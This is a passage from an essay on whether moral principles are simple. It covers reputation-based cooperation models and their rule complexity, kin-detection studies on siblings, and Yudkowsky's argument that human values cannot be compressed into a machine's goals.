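Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, used a finer measure. They wrote each rule as alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative consists of conditions joined by "and". The rule's complexity, κ, is the number of literals in the shortest such expression. Psychologists had already used this count to study how well people learn new concepts.

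To find κ for stern judging, write A for "the donor helped" and R for "the recipient's reputation is good". Two rows of the truth table end in a good reputation. In one the donor helped a good recipient, and in the other he refused a bad one. So a donor is good if

(A and R) or (not-A and not-R)

This expression has four literals. Two rows can merge into a shorter alternative only if they differ in exactly one condition, because that condition then doesn't affect the result. Here the rows differ in both conditions, so they cannot merge and κ = 4.

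Simple standing has three good rows but a shorter expression. Helping earns a good reputation whoever the recipient is, so the two rows where the donor helps merge into A. Helping or refusing a bad recipient also earns a good reputation, so the two rows with a bad recipient merge into not-R. A donor is good if "A or not-R" is true, so κ = 2.

For fourth-order rules, κ ranges from 0 to 32. It is 0 for the rule under which everyone is always good, and 32 when eight of the 16 rows are good and no two of them can merge, so that each needs all four conditions. *The simple logic of cooperation*, a post about the 2018 study, describes a rule in between. Under that rule you are good if you help someone who is good now and was good before, if you are already good and help someone who is good now but was bad before, or if you are bad and refuse to help someone who is bad now and was bad before. Written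 this way, the rule has 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 literals. But a good donor who helps someone good stays good whatever the recipient's past, so "was bad before" is redundant in the second case and κ is 10.

The fourth fact in the study by Santos and colleagues is the recipient's previous reputation. Donors could use it too, which gave them 256 possible strategies. For each of the 65,536 assessment rules, the study simulated a population of 50 people, each starting with a random strategy, with b = 5 and c = 1. Three kinds of error each occurred one time in a hundred: a donor who meant to help failed to do so, an observer assigned the wrong reputation, or a person misremembered somebody's reputation. People changed strategies mostly by imitating others with higher payoffs, as in Nowak's model. Santos and colleagues recorded how often donors helped.

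Under stern judging, donors helped in more than 90 per cent of interactions, and none of the longer rules did better. Only about 130 of the 65,536 rules (0.2 per cent) passed the 90 per cent mark, compared with about 2 per cent of the 256 third-order rules when tested with third-order strategies. Simple standing sustained cooperation in the smaller space, but not when donors had more elaborate strategies available.

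The successful rules shared a pattern for recipients whose reputation has not changed. Donors gain a good name by helping a recipient who has stayed good and lose it by refusing. Good donors keep their good name if they refuse a recipient who has stayed bad and lose it if they help. Four of the leading eight fit this pattern, and stern judging is the shortest of them. The following figures give the literal count for all eight rules, including two that have no common name and are labelled L4 and L5.

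| Assessment rule | A donor is good afterwards if | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | he helped, or the recipient was bad | 2 |
| Standing | he helped, or he was good and the recipient bad | 3 |
| Stern judging | he helped a good recipient or refused a bad one | 4 |
| Staying | he helped a good recipient, or he was good and the recipient bad | 4 |
| Judging | he helped a good recipient, or he was good and refused a bad one | 5 |
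| L4 | he helped a good recipient, refused a bad one, or was good and met a bad one | 6 |
| L5 | he helped a good recipient, refused a bad one, or was bad and met a bad one | 6 |
| Consistent standing | he helped a good recipient, was bad and helped, or was good and refused a bad one | 7 |

Santos and colleagues also ran simulations that deducted a tenth of c from donors' payoffs for every literal in their strategies. Most fourth-order rules then stopped sustaining cooperation, but stern judging, which people can follow with the one-literal strategy "help if the recipient is good", still sustained it. Observers faced no deduction, however complex their assessment rule, so these simulations give little evidence about whether long assessment rules would survive if judging took effort.

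The 2018 results are good evidence that a short rule is enough in the donation game. Simple standing and image scoring are both shorter than stern judging but did worse, so the results do not show that shorter is better. The shortest rule that worked had four literals, but that count depends on the notation. Santos and colleagues point out that other logical forms can be slightly shorter, so κ is an upper bound on a rule's minimum length. In a language with a word for "matches", stern judging needs only two conditions, because a donor is good if his act matches the recipient's reputation.

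### Judging others by one's own standard

The donation game is only one kind of conflict between private and common interest. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, searched for moral systems that work in others as well. They considered all the two-player dilemmas in which each player has the same two options and mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. There are three classes:

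- In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the donation game, refusing always pays better than cooperating.
- In a snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather leave the shovelling to the other, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck.
- In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. Each does best by doing what the other does.

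Both players now act at once, and observers can consider both players' acts and reputations. That makes 16 rows and 65,536 assessment rules. The 2018 study had the same number of rules, but here the partner's act replaces his past reputation as the fourth fact. Combining each rule with each of 16 strategies gives 1,048,576 moral systems. For each system, Peña and colleagues calculated how often people cooperate and the share of possible payoffs in each class at which none of the other 15 strategies could invade. They set the rate of each type of error at 2 per cent for the main results.

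A group of 1,024 systems combined high cooperation with high stability, and a clear gap separated them from the rest. Peña and colleagues describe these systems as discriminating and consistent. They are discriminating because people with a good reputation cooperate with good partners and refuse bad ones. They are consistent because observers judge people by the same strategy. As long as the partner follows it, anyone who does what it prescribes gets a good reputation and anyone who departs from it gets a bad one.

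Consistency works because reputations must distinguish people who follow the strategy from people who don't. If people who don't follow it get good reputations just as often, others cooperate with them just as often, and they may well benefit from not following it.

The definition of a discriminating strategy doesn't specify what people do when their own reputation is bad. They can carry on as before, cooperate with everybody, refuse everybody, or cooperate only with bad partners. Peña and colleagues compare refusing everybody to honour cultures, in which a man repairs his reputation by a show of hostility. Under the matching assessment rules, observers approve of this hostility, and the system is stable in every snowdrift game and stag hunt. The only systems that are stable in every dilemma are ones in which people with a bad reputation cooperate with everybody until it is good again. Peña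 and colleagues call this strategy contrite, and 256 of the 1,024 systems use it. They proved the result for the limiting case in which people always act as they intend and observers almost never err.

### Counting the bits

Picking out one of the 1,048,576 systems takes 20 bits, four for the strategy and 16 for the assessment rule. They divide up as follows:

- Two bits make the strategy discriminating (cooperate with good partners and refuse bad ones when one's own name is good).
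- Eight bits make the assessment rule consistent with the strategy.
- Two bits make the strategy contrite.
- Eight bits stay free, which gives 2⁸ = 256 systems.

The general principle therefore fixes ten bits, and contrition fixes two more. One of the ten only settles which group is called "good" and which "bad". Swapping the two words throughout a moral system changes nobody's behaviour, so Peña and colleagues count each such pair of systems once. The eight free bits cover cases in which the partner departs from the strategy. These cases don't arise if everyone follows the strategy and acts as intended, so how observers would judge them makes no difference.

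Once the strategy is known, the rule "call people good if they followed the strategy" fixes all eight consistency bits. In the terms of the first section, the conditional complexity of those bits given the strategy is very small. The contrite strategy is also short, since "cooperate if your partner is good or you are bad" takes only two literals. Two short sentences can therefore describe a moral system that is stable in all these dilemmas, which is probably the best single result for the view that moral principles are simple.

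Stern judging is one of only two members of the leading eight that are consistent with the strategies that go with them. It is stable in every prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt, but it fails in a third of snowdrift games. Suppose that two drivers get 9 each if both shovel and 0 each if neither does, while a driver who shovels alone gets 7 and the other gets 10. If two drivers who have both lost their good names by mistake meet, under stern judging they refuse to shovel and get 0. Observers then restore both names, because refusing a bad partner is right. Each driver's next partner will almost certainly be good, in which case both shovel and he gets 9.

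A contrite newcomer in the same position shovels and gets 7. Observers disapprove because he helped a bad partner, so his name stays bad. In the next meeting he shovels again, but his partner refuses to help him because of his bad name, and he gets another 7. His total is 14 against the others' 9, so contrite newcomers can invade. The reverse invasion fails. Among contrite people, a newcomer who refuses his bad partner gets 10, but he loses his chance of a good name and gets 7 in the next round. His total is 17, while contrite people get 9 in each round, for a total of 18. This problem doesn't arise in the donation game, because helping someone who refuses you always brings a net loss.

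Among the leading eight, only consistent standing is stable everywhere. It has seven literals, more than any of the others, but Peña and colleagues describe it as the simplest of the 256. So the extra dilemmas raise the minimum from four literals to seven, though if the description language has a word for "matches", the increase is only from two conditions to three. The 2018 conclusion that stern judging combines the most cooperation with the least complexity holds for the donation game, but people who face a mixture of dilemmas need a rule that also considers the standing of the person they are judging.

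They could instead keep a separate rule for each class of dilemma. Peña and colleagues mention simple standing for prisoner's dilemmas, standing for snowdrift games and L5 for stag hunts, each of which is stable in its own class. Together these rules have 11 literals, and everyone in the society would also have to recognise which game they were playing and switch rules at the same time. One principle that covers many games can be shorter than a list of separate rules, as with the general preferences that DiGiovanni and colleagues studied.

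Larger groups do not seem to need much longer principles either. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses three people deciding whether to pay into a common pot. An assessment rule for this game has 12 entries, because a player may face two, one or no good partners. Wei and colleagues found 128 rules that remained stable and highly cooperative even when paying in was barely worthwhile for the group. They summarise these rules as "all good, help; one bad, halt", which fixes five entries, the same number as in the leading eight, and leaves seven free. A short principle can still leave a society fragile, because 12 of the 128 systems have a tipping point below which good reputations collapse and almost everyone ends up bad.

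### When people form their own opinions

In every search described so far, each verdict reaches the whole population, so nobody disagrees about anyone's reputation. Real people often do disagree.

Mistakes alone need not destroy cooperation if verdicts are public. Glynatsi and colleagues worked out exactly when each third-order rule is stable at any rate of error. Under stern judging, a person's reputation lasts only until he next acts as a donor, and in the meantime he can expect on average one turn as a recipient, so a good name is worth b. If observers record the wrong verdict with probability μ, helping a good recipient raises the donor's chance of a good name from μ to 1 − μ. Helping therefore pays if

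(1 − 2μ)b > c

With an error rate of 10 per cent, b must be more than 1.25 times c. If donors also fail in 10 per cent of their attempts to help, and observers mistake 10 per cent of refusals for help, the threshold rises to about 1.54, still far below the ratio of 5 that Santos and colleagues used.

Simple standing has half as many literals as stern judging and exactly the same threshold. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that stern judging does better in simulations because people who depart from it lose more. Staying, which has four literals like stern judging, tolerates the widest range of errors of the leading eight.

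Private opinions alone need not destroy cooperation either. In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, Perret, Krellner and Han (2021) studied a very large population playing the donation game, where everyone has their own opinion of everyone else. The assessment rules evolve along with the strategies, so people can judge by different standards. The study compared 258 combinations of assessment rule and strategy, after merging those that differ only in which label they call good. Without errors, 15 cooperative combinations resisted every rival, whatever share of people began with a good reputation. Four of them were stable whenever b exceeded c, and the others needed a larger benefit.

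But when Perret and colleagues combined private opinions with errors, all 15 became unstable. Only always refusing to help remained stable, even when help was worth 20 times what the helper gave up.

Under stern judging, one mistake can spread. For example, Ann thinks Carl is good, but Bea has misheard a story and thinks he is bad. When Dan helps Carl, Ann thinks Dan is good and Bea thinks he is bad. Then Eve refuses to help Dan, so Ann thinks Eve is bad and Bea thinks she is good. Each new act can pass the disagreement on to another person, even though both women apply the rule correctly. This couldn't happen under image scoring, because Ann and Bea would look only at what Dan and Eve did.

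All 15 of Perret and colleagues' cooperative combinations reduce such conflicts by letting a good person who helps a bad one keep his good name, since the donor may think better of the recipient than the observer does. In the 1,024 systems of Peña and colleagues, such a donor loses his good name. So the principle that does so well with public reputations includes a verdict opposite to the one that private opinions seem to require.

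The finding that only constant refusal is stable is weaker evidence against cooperation than it sounds. Perret and colleagues assumed that any payoff advantage, however slight, lets a new strategy take over. They note that in a finite population, where chance plays a part, one of the 15 could still be more common than constant refusal, and that people might bring their opinions back into agreement by talking to one another. The donors in their model also ignored their own reputations, which excluded the contrite strategy.

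Schmid and colleagues tried a different remedy. They replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with a score from −5 to 5. Each approved act adds a point, each disapproved act subtracts one, and anyone with a score of zero or more counts as good. A single misunderstanding then rarely changes how people treat someone. They simulated 50 people who misread 5 per cent of the acts they saw, and let each of the leading eight compete with constant help and constant refusal. People used standing, consistent standing and staying more than 80 per cent of the time, and cooperation under these rules came close to 90 per cent. Judging did somewhat less well. Cooperation failed completely only under stern judging.

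Schmid and colleagues trace the difference to one entry in the table. Under stern judging, a bad person who refuses to help another bad person becomes good, so someone who never helps anybody can regain a good reputation whenever an observer thinks badly of the person he refused. He can't regain it this way under any of the four rules that did well.

Consistent standing is one of those four, and the only member of the leading eight that Peña and colleagues found stable in every dilemma. In the simulations of Schmid and colleagues, people used it 89 per cent of the time, even with simple good and bad labels. This result is encouraging for a rule of seven literals, but the rule competed with only two alternatives, whereas Perret and colleagues let every combination in their model compete.

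The remedy adds to the description in a way that the literal count doesn't capture. In a group of 50, each person has to remember 49 reputations, which takes 49 bits with two labels and about 170 with 11 possible scores. Schmid and colleagues got the most cooperation from an intermediate number of scores, because a long scale protects people from unfair verdicts but also takes longer to expose those who never help. Other researchers have proposed empathy or public institutions as remedies, and a full description would have to include these too.

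### What the literal count leaves out

Four literals are enough for stern judging only because the observer already knows whether the donor helped and whether the recipient was good. A simulation stores each of these facts as a single bit. The count includes the logic for reaching a verdict from these facts, but not the work of establishing them.

Deciding what counts as help can be hard, as with the loan to a gambler in the first section. Peña and colleagues define cooperation by its payoffs. Each player prefers his partner to cooperate, and both are better off if both cooperate than if neither does. To use that definition, the lender and anyone who judges him have to know what the loan will do for the gambler. A contrite person can follow the same strategy in every dilemma without knowing the dilemma's class, but he still has to recognise which option is cooperative.

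The recipient's reputation is no easier to determine. It depends on an earlier judgement of how he treated someone else, which depended in turn on that person's reputation, and so on. In the model, the latest judgement is a single word that everyone accepts. Outside the model, a man may be generous with money but unreliable with secrets, and an observer would have to decide which trait matters when judging a neighbour who refuses to help him.

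The count would also stay the same if "helped" were replaced with "kept the fast". A rule that approves of people who fast in good company and eat in bad company still has four literals. Whether such a rule could spread would depend on the payoffs, which the count also leaves out.

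## The cues through which evolved moral responses work

Outside a simulation, people have to use what they see and hear to judge who has helped and who deserves help. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, argue that much of the complexity of morality lies in how people make these judgments. They have worked out one case, how people treat their siblings, in unusual detail.

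### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour helping relatives who never return the help. A relative may carry the same gene that led the helper to help. Write r for relatedness, the chance that both inherited the gene from a common ancestor. If b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring, a gene for helping spreads if

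rb > c

In *Human kin detection*, Bressan and Kramer give relatedness (r) as one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings and one-eighth for first cousins. In theory, a gene could spread by leading its carrier to die to save more than two full siblings or eight first cousins.

Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, derive the rule by comparing three inherited designs. Selfish people never help a sibling at a cost to themselves. Indiscriminate people help whenever the benefit to the sibling, b, exceeds the cost to themselves, c. Hamiltonian people help only when half of b exceeds c. Suppose a man has food that would let him raise one more child or let his sister raise three more. If he keeps it, his design gains one copy. If he gives it to her, his design gains 1.5 copies on average, because she has an even chance of carrying it, so selfish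 people do worst. If the food would let his sister raise only 1.5 more children, giving it away gains 0.75 copies, which is less than he would gain by keeping it, so indiscriminate people do worst. Hamiltonian people make the better choice in both cases and eventually replace the others.

The rule fits on one line because its three letters stand for quantities nobody can observe. Cosmides and colleagues stress that it describes a selection pressure, not a decision procedure. A woman with a piece of venison can't know how many children she or her sister will have because of it. She can only respond to signs that used to correlate with reproductive success, such as how hungry, old or healthy each of them is. Cosmides and colleagues admit that psychologists know surprisingly little about how people combine these signs. Relatedness is just as hard to observe, since nobody can see another person's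 genes.

Mistakes about relatedness also matter for mating. Everyone carries some genes that do harm only if a child inherits a copy from each parent. If a woman carries one, her brother has a one-half chance of carrying it too, and each of them passes it on with a chance of one-half, so a child they had together would have a one-in-eight chance of getting two copies. Cosmides and colleagues cite a 1971 study of women who had children both by a father or brother and by unrelated men. Of the children by close relatives, 54 per cent died or had a severe mental handicap or congenital disorder, compared with 8.7 per cent of their half-siblings. An estimate of relatedness would therefore be useful for deciding whom to avoid as a mate as well as whom to help.

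### How a child could recognise a sibling

In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides proposed that people unconsciously keep such an estimate for everyone they know well. They called it the kinship index and suggested that it depends mainly on two cues.

The newborn cue is the sight of one's own mother caring for a new baby, who among our ancestors was very probably a sibling. Only older siblings can use this cue, because younger ones weren't yet born when their mother nursed the others. The residence cue is the number of years two children live together before adulthood. Hunter-gatherer bands often split up and merged again, but children stayed with their parents, especially their mothers, so siblings spent more time together than other children.

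Lieberman and colleagues argue that children could not learn from experience which cues indicate kinship. To learn that living together predicts relatedness, a child would already have to know who their relatives were. If this is right, natural selection must have built in the cues, which adds specific content to what people inherit.

Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, give three replies to the objection that adults tell children who their relatives are. Kinship words are imprecise, since an "aunt" may be a parent's sister or just the wife of a parent's brother. A mother is equally related to all her children, so she has no evolutionary reason to teach them to favour full siblings over half-siblings. And many animals recognise kin without language. These are good reasons why selection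 might have favoured other cues, but they don't show that people ignore what they are told.

### What the 2007 study found

Researchers can't assign children to families, so Lieberman and colleagues compared more than 600 people whose childhoods happened to differ. They measured altruism by asking participants how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. They measured sexual aversion by asking participants to rate or rank how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling. For moral condemnation, participants ranked 19 wrongs committed by strangers, which ranged from smoking marijuana to molesting a child and included consensual sex between a brother and sister. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides had already used this ranking in a 2003 paper on incest.

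The table gives the correlation between each response and years of shared residence. A correlation of 0 means the response did not rise or fall with residence, and 1 would mean it rose in perfect step.

| Response | Cases | Newborn cue absent | Newborn cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 287 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral condemnation of sibling incest | 74 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Sexual disgust, ranked | 243 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
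| Sexual disgust, rated (men only) | 246 | 0.24 | −0.18 |

The longer people had lived with a sibling, the more generous, disgusted and condemning they were, but only if they hadn't seen their mother care for that sibling as a newborn. Those who had seen it were highly altruistic however long they had lived together, averaging 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 16, compared with 7.0 for the others. Without the newborn cue, people needed 14 to 18 years of living together to reach the same level, or 14 to 16 according to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Kin Detection*, the researchers' own summary.

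Older siblings allow a more direct comparison of the two cues because they can have both. Across 128 pairs, the newborn cue correlated with altruism at 0.32, and at 0.22 after Lieberman and colleagues controlled for residence. Residence correlated with altruism at 0.24, but at only 0.04 after they controlled for the newborn cue. So the newborn cue seems to override the residence cue.

Lieberman and colleagues infer the kinship index from this pattern. They argue that if each cue affected altruism and disgust separately, the effects of the two cues should add up, but the effects don't. The same override also appears in both kinds of response, which suggests that the mind combines the cues once and uses the result for both. The data can't rule out two separate mechanisms that happen to follow the same procedure. Part of the argument for a single index is that it makes a shorter description.

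The evidence on moral judgement is the weakest. Only 74 people had exactly one sibling of the opposite sex and could be included, and 27 of them had the newborn cue. Their answers followed the same pattern as the others, but the test of whether the newborn cue changes the effect of residence was not statistically significant (P = 0.12).

### Belief and other explanations

Lieberman and colleagues also concluded that residence predicts people's responses better than their beliefs about who is related to them, but the data support this only for incest. Among younger siblings, residence still predicted moral condemnation and both kinds of disgust after controlling for belief, while belief predicted none of them after controlling for residence. Belief was the better predictor of altruism, correlating with it at 0.29 when residence was held constant, while residence correlated with it at only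 0.12 when belief was held constant, just short of significance. So people avoid sex with those they grew up with whether or not they believe they are related, but their beliefs about who is family partly determine whom they help.

A further test used people who had older stepsiblings or adoptive siblings and knew they weren't related. The longer they had lived together, the more they helped their siblings (a correlation of 0.38 across 22 pairs) and the more disgust the men felt at the idea of sex with them (0.47 across 16 pairs). Lieberman and colleagues take this to show that the cues prevail when they conflict with belief. But the test shows only that living together still affects people who know they are unrelated. It can't show how much the belief itself mattered, because everyone in these small groups held the same belief.

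Condemnation of sibling incest did not increase with years spent living with a sibling of the same sex, and longer residence did not go with harsher judgements of robbery or drunkenness, or with greater generosity to people in general. These findings count against the explanation that siblings who live together for longer come from more stable or traditional families, which also teach stricter morals. On most measures, the total number of years predicted responses better than the age at which living together began, which is evidence against earlier researchers' idea that an early critical period is what matters.

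An older child who is at home when a baby arrives may also feed and carry it, and this could create the attachment that Lieberman and colleagues attribute to the newborn cue. They accept that the real cues might be others closely correlated with the two they measured. Bressan and Kramer suggest several more, including similar looks, similar smell and emotional closeness.

### Six more samples

Sznycer and colleagues looked for the same pattern in altruism among students in California, Hawaii, Belgium and Argentina and among villagers on the Caribbean island of Dominica. The villagers said how willing they would be to give a sibling half their participation fee, nurse a sibling through an illness, or serve some of a sibling's prison sentence.

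In five of the six samples, people were more altruistic toward siblings they had lived with longer when the newborn cue was absent, with correlations from 0.35 in Dominica to 0.63 in Hawaii. When the cue was present, the number of years together made no significant difference. The Argentine students showed the same pattern only weakly. They had answered a single question about how much a sibling could count on them, and their average answer was 8.6 out of 9, which left little variation to explain.

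These results support the two cues fairly strongly, though they are not fully independent of the original study. Lieberman worked on both, and the first Californian sample has the same age range, average age and spread of ages as the 2007 altruism sample, so the two may share participants.

In the five samples where the pattern was clear, the two cues and their interaction accounted for 24 to 31 per cent of the variation in how a person treated different siblings. That is a large share for psychology, but more than two-thirds of the variation remains unexplained. When Sznycer and colleagues pooled samples that had used the same questions, the degree of relatedness people reported also predicted altruism separately from the cues.

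Having seen one's father with the newborn made no detectable difference, although this cue could help tell full siblings from half-siblings. Some of these comparisons involved few people and could have missed a small effect. If the result is right, the mind's procedure for recognising younger siblings is cruder than Hamilton's rule, which gives a half-sibling half the weight of a full sibling.

### From disgust to a moral verdict

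It isn't obvious why a person's own aversion should make him condemn strangers. Cosmides and colleagues report a 2012 study by Lieberman and Lobel of adults who had grown up on an Israeli kibbutz, where unrelated children of similar ages slept, ate and bathed together. The longer they had lived with classmates of the opposite sex, the more disgusting they found the idea of sex with them, and the more wrong they thought it would be for kibbutz classmates to have sex. Once Lieberman and Lobel controlled for disgust, the link between time lived together and moral judgment disappeared. This suggests that living together causes disgust, which causes condemnation, though a correlational study can't establish that order. Time lived with classmates was unrelated to how wrong people thought sex between siblings was.

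Older evidence also comes from marriage records in Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl and raised her as their son's future wife. These marriages produced fewer children and more divorces than others, as the sociologist Edward Westermarck's 1891 theory of childhood association would predict. Critics including Leavitt (1990) and Shor and Simchai (2009) have challenged this theory and the evidence for it.

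Cosmides and colleagues cite the anthropologist Robin Fox's finding that explicit bans on incest are most common where boys and girls grow up apart. Societies where brothers and sisters live closely together tend to have no ban or a relaxed attitude to incest. So the length of a society's stated code is a poor guide to its members' morality, because people may leave unstated whatever they all feel anyway.

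### One rule, several verdicts

Hamilton's rule would give members of a family different answers even if they could all measure r, b and c perfectly. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out that family members are related to each other to different degrees, so selection should lead them to disagree about who owes what to whom. Suppose you could help your sister, at a benefit to her of 5. You are twice as related to yourself as to her, so you should be willing to help at any cost to you up to 2.5. She counts your costs at half their value, so she should expect your help at any cost up to 10. Your mother is equally related to both of you, so she should want you to help at any cost up to 5.

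| Cost to you | Your view | Your mother's view | Your sister's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Help | Help | Help |
| 2.5 to 5 | Don't help | Help | Help |
| 5 to 10 | Don't help | Don't help | Help |
| Above 10 | Don't help | Don't help | Don't help |

Cosmides and colleagues argue that these preferences will feel like moral views about what you ought to do. They also expect your view to change if your sister is the one who could help, which will make you look like a hypocrite. They deny that the mother's view is the impartial one. She weighs her children equally because doing so spread her genes, just as weighing them unequally spread yours.

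Theory predicts this, but the kin-detection studies did not test it. If the prediction is correct, it supports both sides. One short formula, "weigh everyone's welfare by how closely they are related to you", generates every entry in the table. But for costs between 2.5 and 10, no rule about siblings will match everyone's intuitions.

### Many specialised systems

Kin detection illustrates a broader claim by Cosmides and colleagues. In their view, people have separate moral systems rather than one general faculty that applies the same principles everywhere. Each system deals with one kind of social problem that their ancestors regularly faced, such as raising children, trading favours, hunting in groups or choosing a mate, and each has its own triggers, concepts, emotions and rules of inference.

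The argument is that behaviour which succeeds in one setting fails in another. Friends stop helping someone who never repays them, but close relatives don't need repayment. A group has to punish people who take without contributing, whereas someone with a single unreliable partner can find another. A mind that used one policy for all these settings would have left fewer descendants than a mind that could tell them apart. Giving people the single goal of having as many descendants as possible wouldn't have solved the problem either, because nobody could work out which of their actions would achieve it.

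Food sharing shows what a trigger might look like. The Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, shared meat and honey throughout the band but kept most plant foods within the family or among regular exchange partners. Getting any of these foods takes effort, but success in hunting and finding honey also depends heavily on luck. In the tribal societies studied, hunters return empty-handed more than half the time. Sharing meat widely helps everyone eat when their own hunts fail, while sharing plant foods widely would mainly benefit people who didn't gather any. Cosmides and colleagues therefore expect people's sense of what is fair to depend on whether they attribute a shortage to bad luck or to laziness.

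Their most detailed example is the detection of cheats. Ana tells Bea, "If you babysit my son, I will give you a sack of avocados." Logically, this conditional is violated only if Bea babysits and gets no avocados. People asked to check whether Ana broke the agreement look for exactly that. But people asked whether Bea broke it check whether she took the avocados without babysitting, which doesn't violate the conditional. They are looking for someone who took a benefit without meeting its condition. They also look harder if the violation was deliberate, if the violator stood to gain from it and if cheating was easy. Cosmides and colleagues conclude that the mind has a special procedure for finding cheats, separate from its general ability to find broken rules.

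Tit-for-tat uses one bit to record whether the partner helped, but a person needs to represent benefits, requirements, entitlements and intentions to tell a cheat from an unlucky friend.

Cues can also explain behaviour that looks like unconditional kindness. Cosmides and colleagues describe 2011 simulations by Delton and others, in which players had to guess whether they would meet a new partner again. If helping gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the helper, a player loses 1 by helping someone who refuses and never returns, but misses out on 20 by refusing someone who would have cooperated for ten rounds. When half of all encounters were one-off, players evolved to help about 90 per cent of the time even when they had good reason to think they would never meet the partner again. A person who returns a stranger's wallet may have inherited a similar bias towards helping.

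The case for separate systems shows persuasively that people need to distinguish situations, but it is weaker as an argument that they need separate principles. "Share widely what depends on luck," for example, is a short rule that covers meat, honey and anything else with the same pattern of risk. In the models of Peña and colleagues and of DiGiovanni and colleagues, a single rule or preference could serve for several games. Cosmides and colleagues would reply that those games all used the same kind of payoff, while courtship and warfare have little in common. But they do not say how many systems there are or how much these share, so nobody can calculate the total description length.

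### Crude signals and learned concepts

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about how the brain produces social instincts, raises a problem for any account of inherited moral responses. Genes can't easily build a reaction to the thought of one's sister losing her job, because each brain learns the concepts "sister" and "job" for itself and stores them in its own way. They can build a reaction to a simple signal, such as a cry or a touch. On his account, these innate reactions come first, and learning then connects them to concepts.

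Kin detection needs a connection of this kind. Even the newborn cue, which sounds simple, requires a child to recognise his mother, distinguish this baby from others and still treat the same person differently twenty years later. If learning supplies most of this, the inherited part can have a much shorter description than the adult's full disposition. The full disposition still takes just as long to describe, because it includes what was learned.

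Experiments on harm suggest that people can respond to a crude signal of harm even when they know no harm will result. In 2012 the psychologist Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked volunteers to perform pretend attacks, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. The volunteers knew nobody would get hurt, yet their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made a similar harmless movement. The feel of performing a typically violent act seems to be enough to cause aversion. But Cushman and colleagues measured a bodily reaction, which a person can have without judging the act wrong.

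If any feeling of disgust made people's moral judgments more severe, a bad smell in the room should make them condemn a theft more harshly. Some early experiments reported such effects. When Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available studies in 2015, they found only a small average effect, which disappeared once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A later replication across several laboratories, in which volunteers had a bitter drink before judging other people's misdeeds, also found no reliable effect.

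These failures count against a looser version of the complexity view, in which all sorts of passing sensations shape moral judgement. They suggest that a full description of people's verdicts can leave out details such as the smell of the room. The failures are still consistent with the kibbutz study, where people felt disgust at the act they were judging.

### How long is the description of kin detection?

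For siblings, the mechanism that Lieberman and colleagues propose is itself fairly short. Let 1 stand for the level of kinship that the newborn cue produces, and take 16 years as the time needed to reach it by living together. A programmer could then write roughly:

`kinship = 1 if saw_mother_nurse(child) else years_together(child) / 16`

Two more lines would make help increase with `kinship` and sexual attraction decrease with it. The resulting program is longer than rb > c, but no longer than some of the reputation rules. Someone who thinks morality is simple can also point out that Lieberman and colleagues predicted the two cues from Hamilton's theory and some facts about how hunter-gatherers live. In the first section's terms, the cues have low conditional complexity given that background. Cosmides and colleagues themselves expect moral diversity to turn out orderly, much as one law of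 gravitation explains the different orbits of Earth and Neptune.

However, a child does not have Hamilton's theory or a survey of hunter-gatherer life. His mind must already contain the cues or some means of acquiring them, so a description of his disposition has to include them even if a biologist could derive them. The description must also include `saw_mother_nurse`, which hides as much detail as `has_helped` did, and a way to estimate what the help is worth to each person. The line of code covers only siblings, and according to evidence from Sznycer and colleagues, it captures less than a third of the differences in how generously people treat them.

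## The claim that human values cannot be compressed

In *Complexity of value* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a machine's goals would have to contain a large amount of data to cover everything people care about, and that a machine with short, simple goals would not do what people consider right. He imagines a programmer who has to finish writing the goals before switching the machine on, and a machine that can learn nothing more from people afterwards. He uses a machine as his example because it has had no human upbringing, so the programmer can't leave anything out as common knowledge.

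### Frankena's list

William Frankena's list of terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, has 18 entries. They include life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation.

The list could be shortened if some of the values on it matter only as means to others. Freedom, for example, might matter only because free people tend to be happier. Yudkowsky tests such proposals by asking what someone with unlimited power would do if he cared only about happiness. A ruler with little power may well give his subjects more freedom to make them happier, but one with unlimited power has more effective methods that don't involve freedom, such as creating a vast number of brains and keeping them at maximum pleasure. Anyone who dislikes that outcome must value something besides happiness.

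A convinced hedonist can reply that the outcome is excellent and the dislike of it is a prejudice. The test therefore can't refute the view that only happiness is worth wanting. But it does show that most people want other things too, and Yudkowsky's claim is about the length of a description of what people actually want.

### How one pressure produced many drives

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why the list of human values should be long. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes. A human engineer trying to spread genes might have built people who wanted only that and worked out everything else they should do from that one goal. They would eat because food helps them reproduce, and would have no interest in harmful sweets or in sex with contraception, both of which real people enjoy.

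For millions of years before our ancestors could reason about distant consequences, animals learned from rewards. An animal can't foresee that sugar eaten in autumn will help it have young the next summer, but it can enjoy the taste of an apple. Selection therefore produced a separate reward for each thing that had tended to increase reproduction, including food, sex, alliances, helping siblings and discovering important truths. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get these rewards. Replacing all these rewards with a single goal would have meant redesigning the brain, and selection can only modify brains a little at a time.

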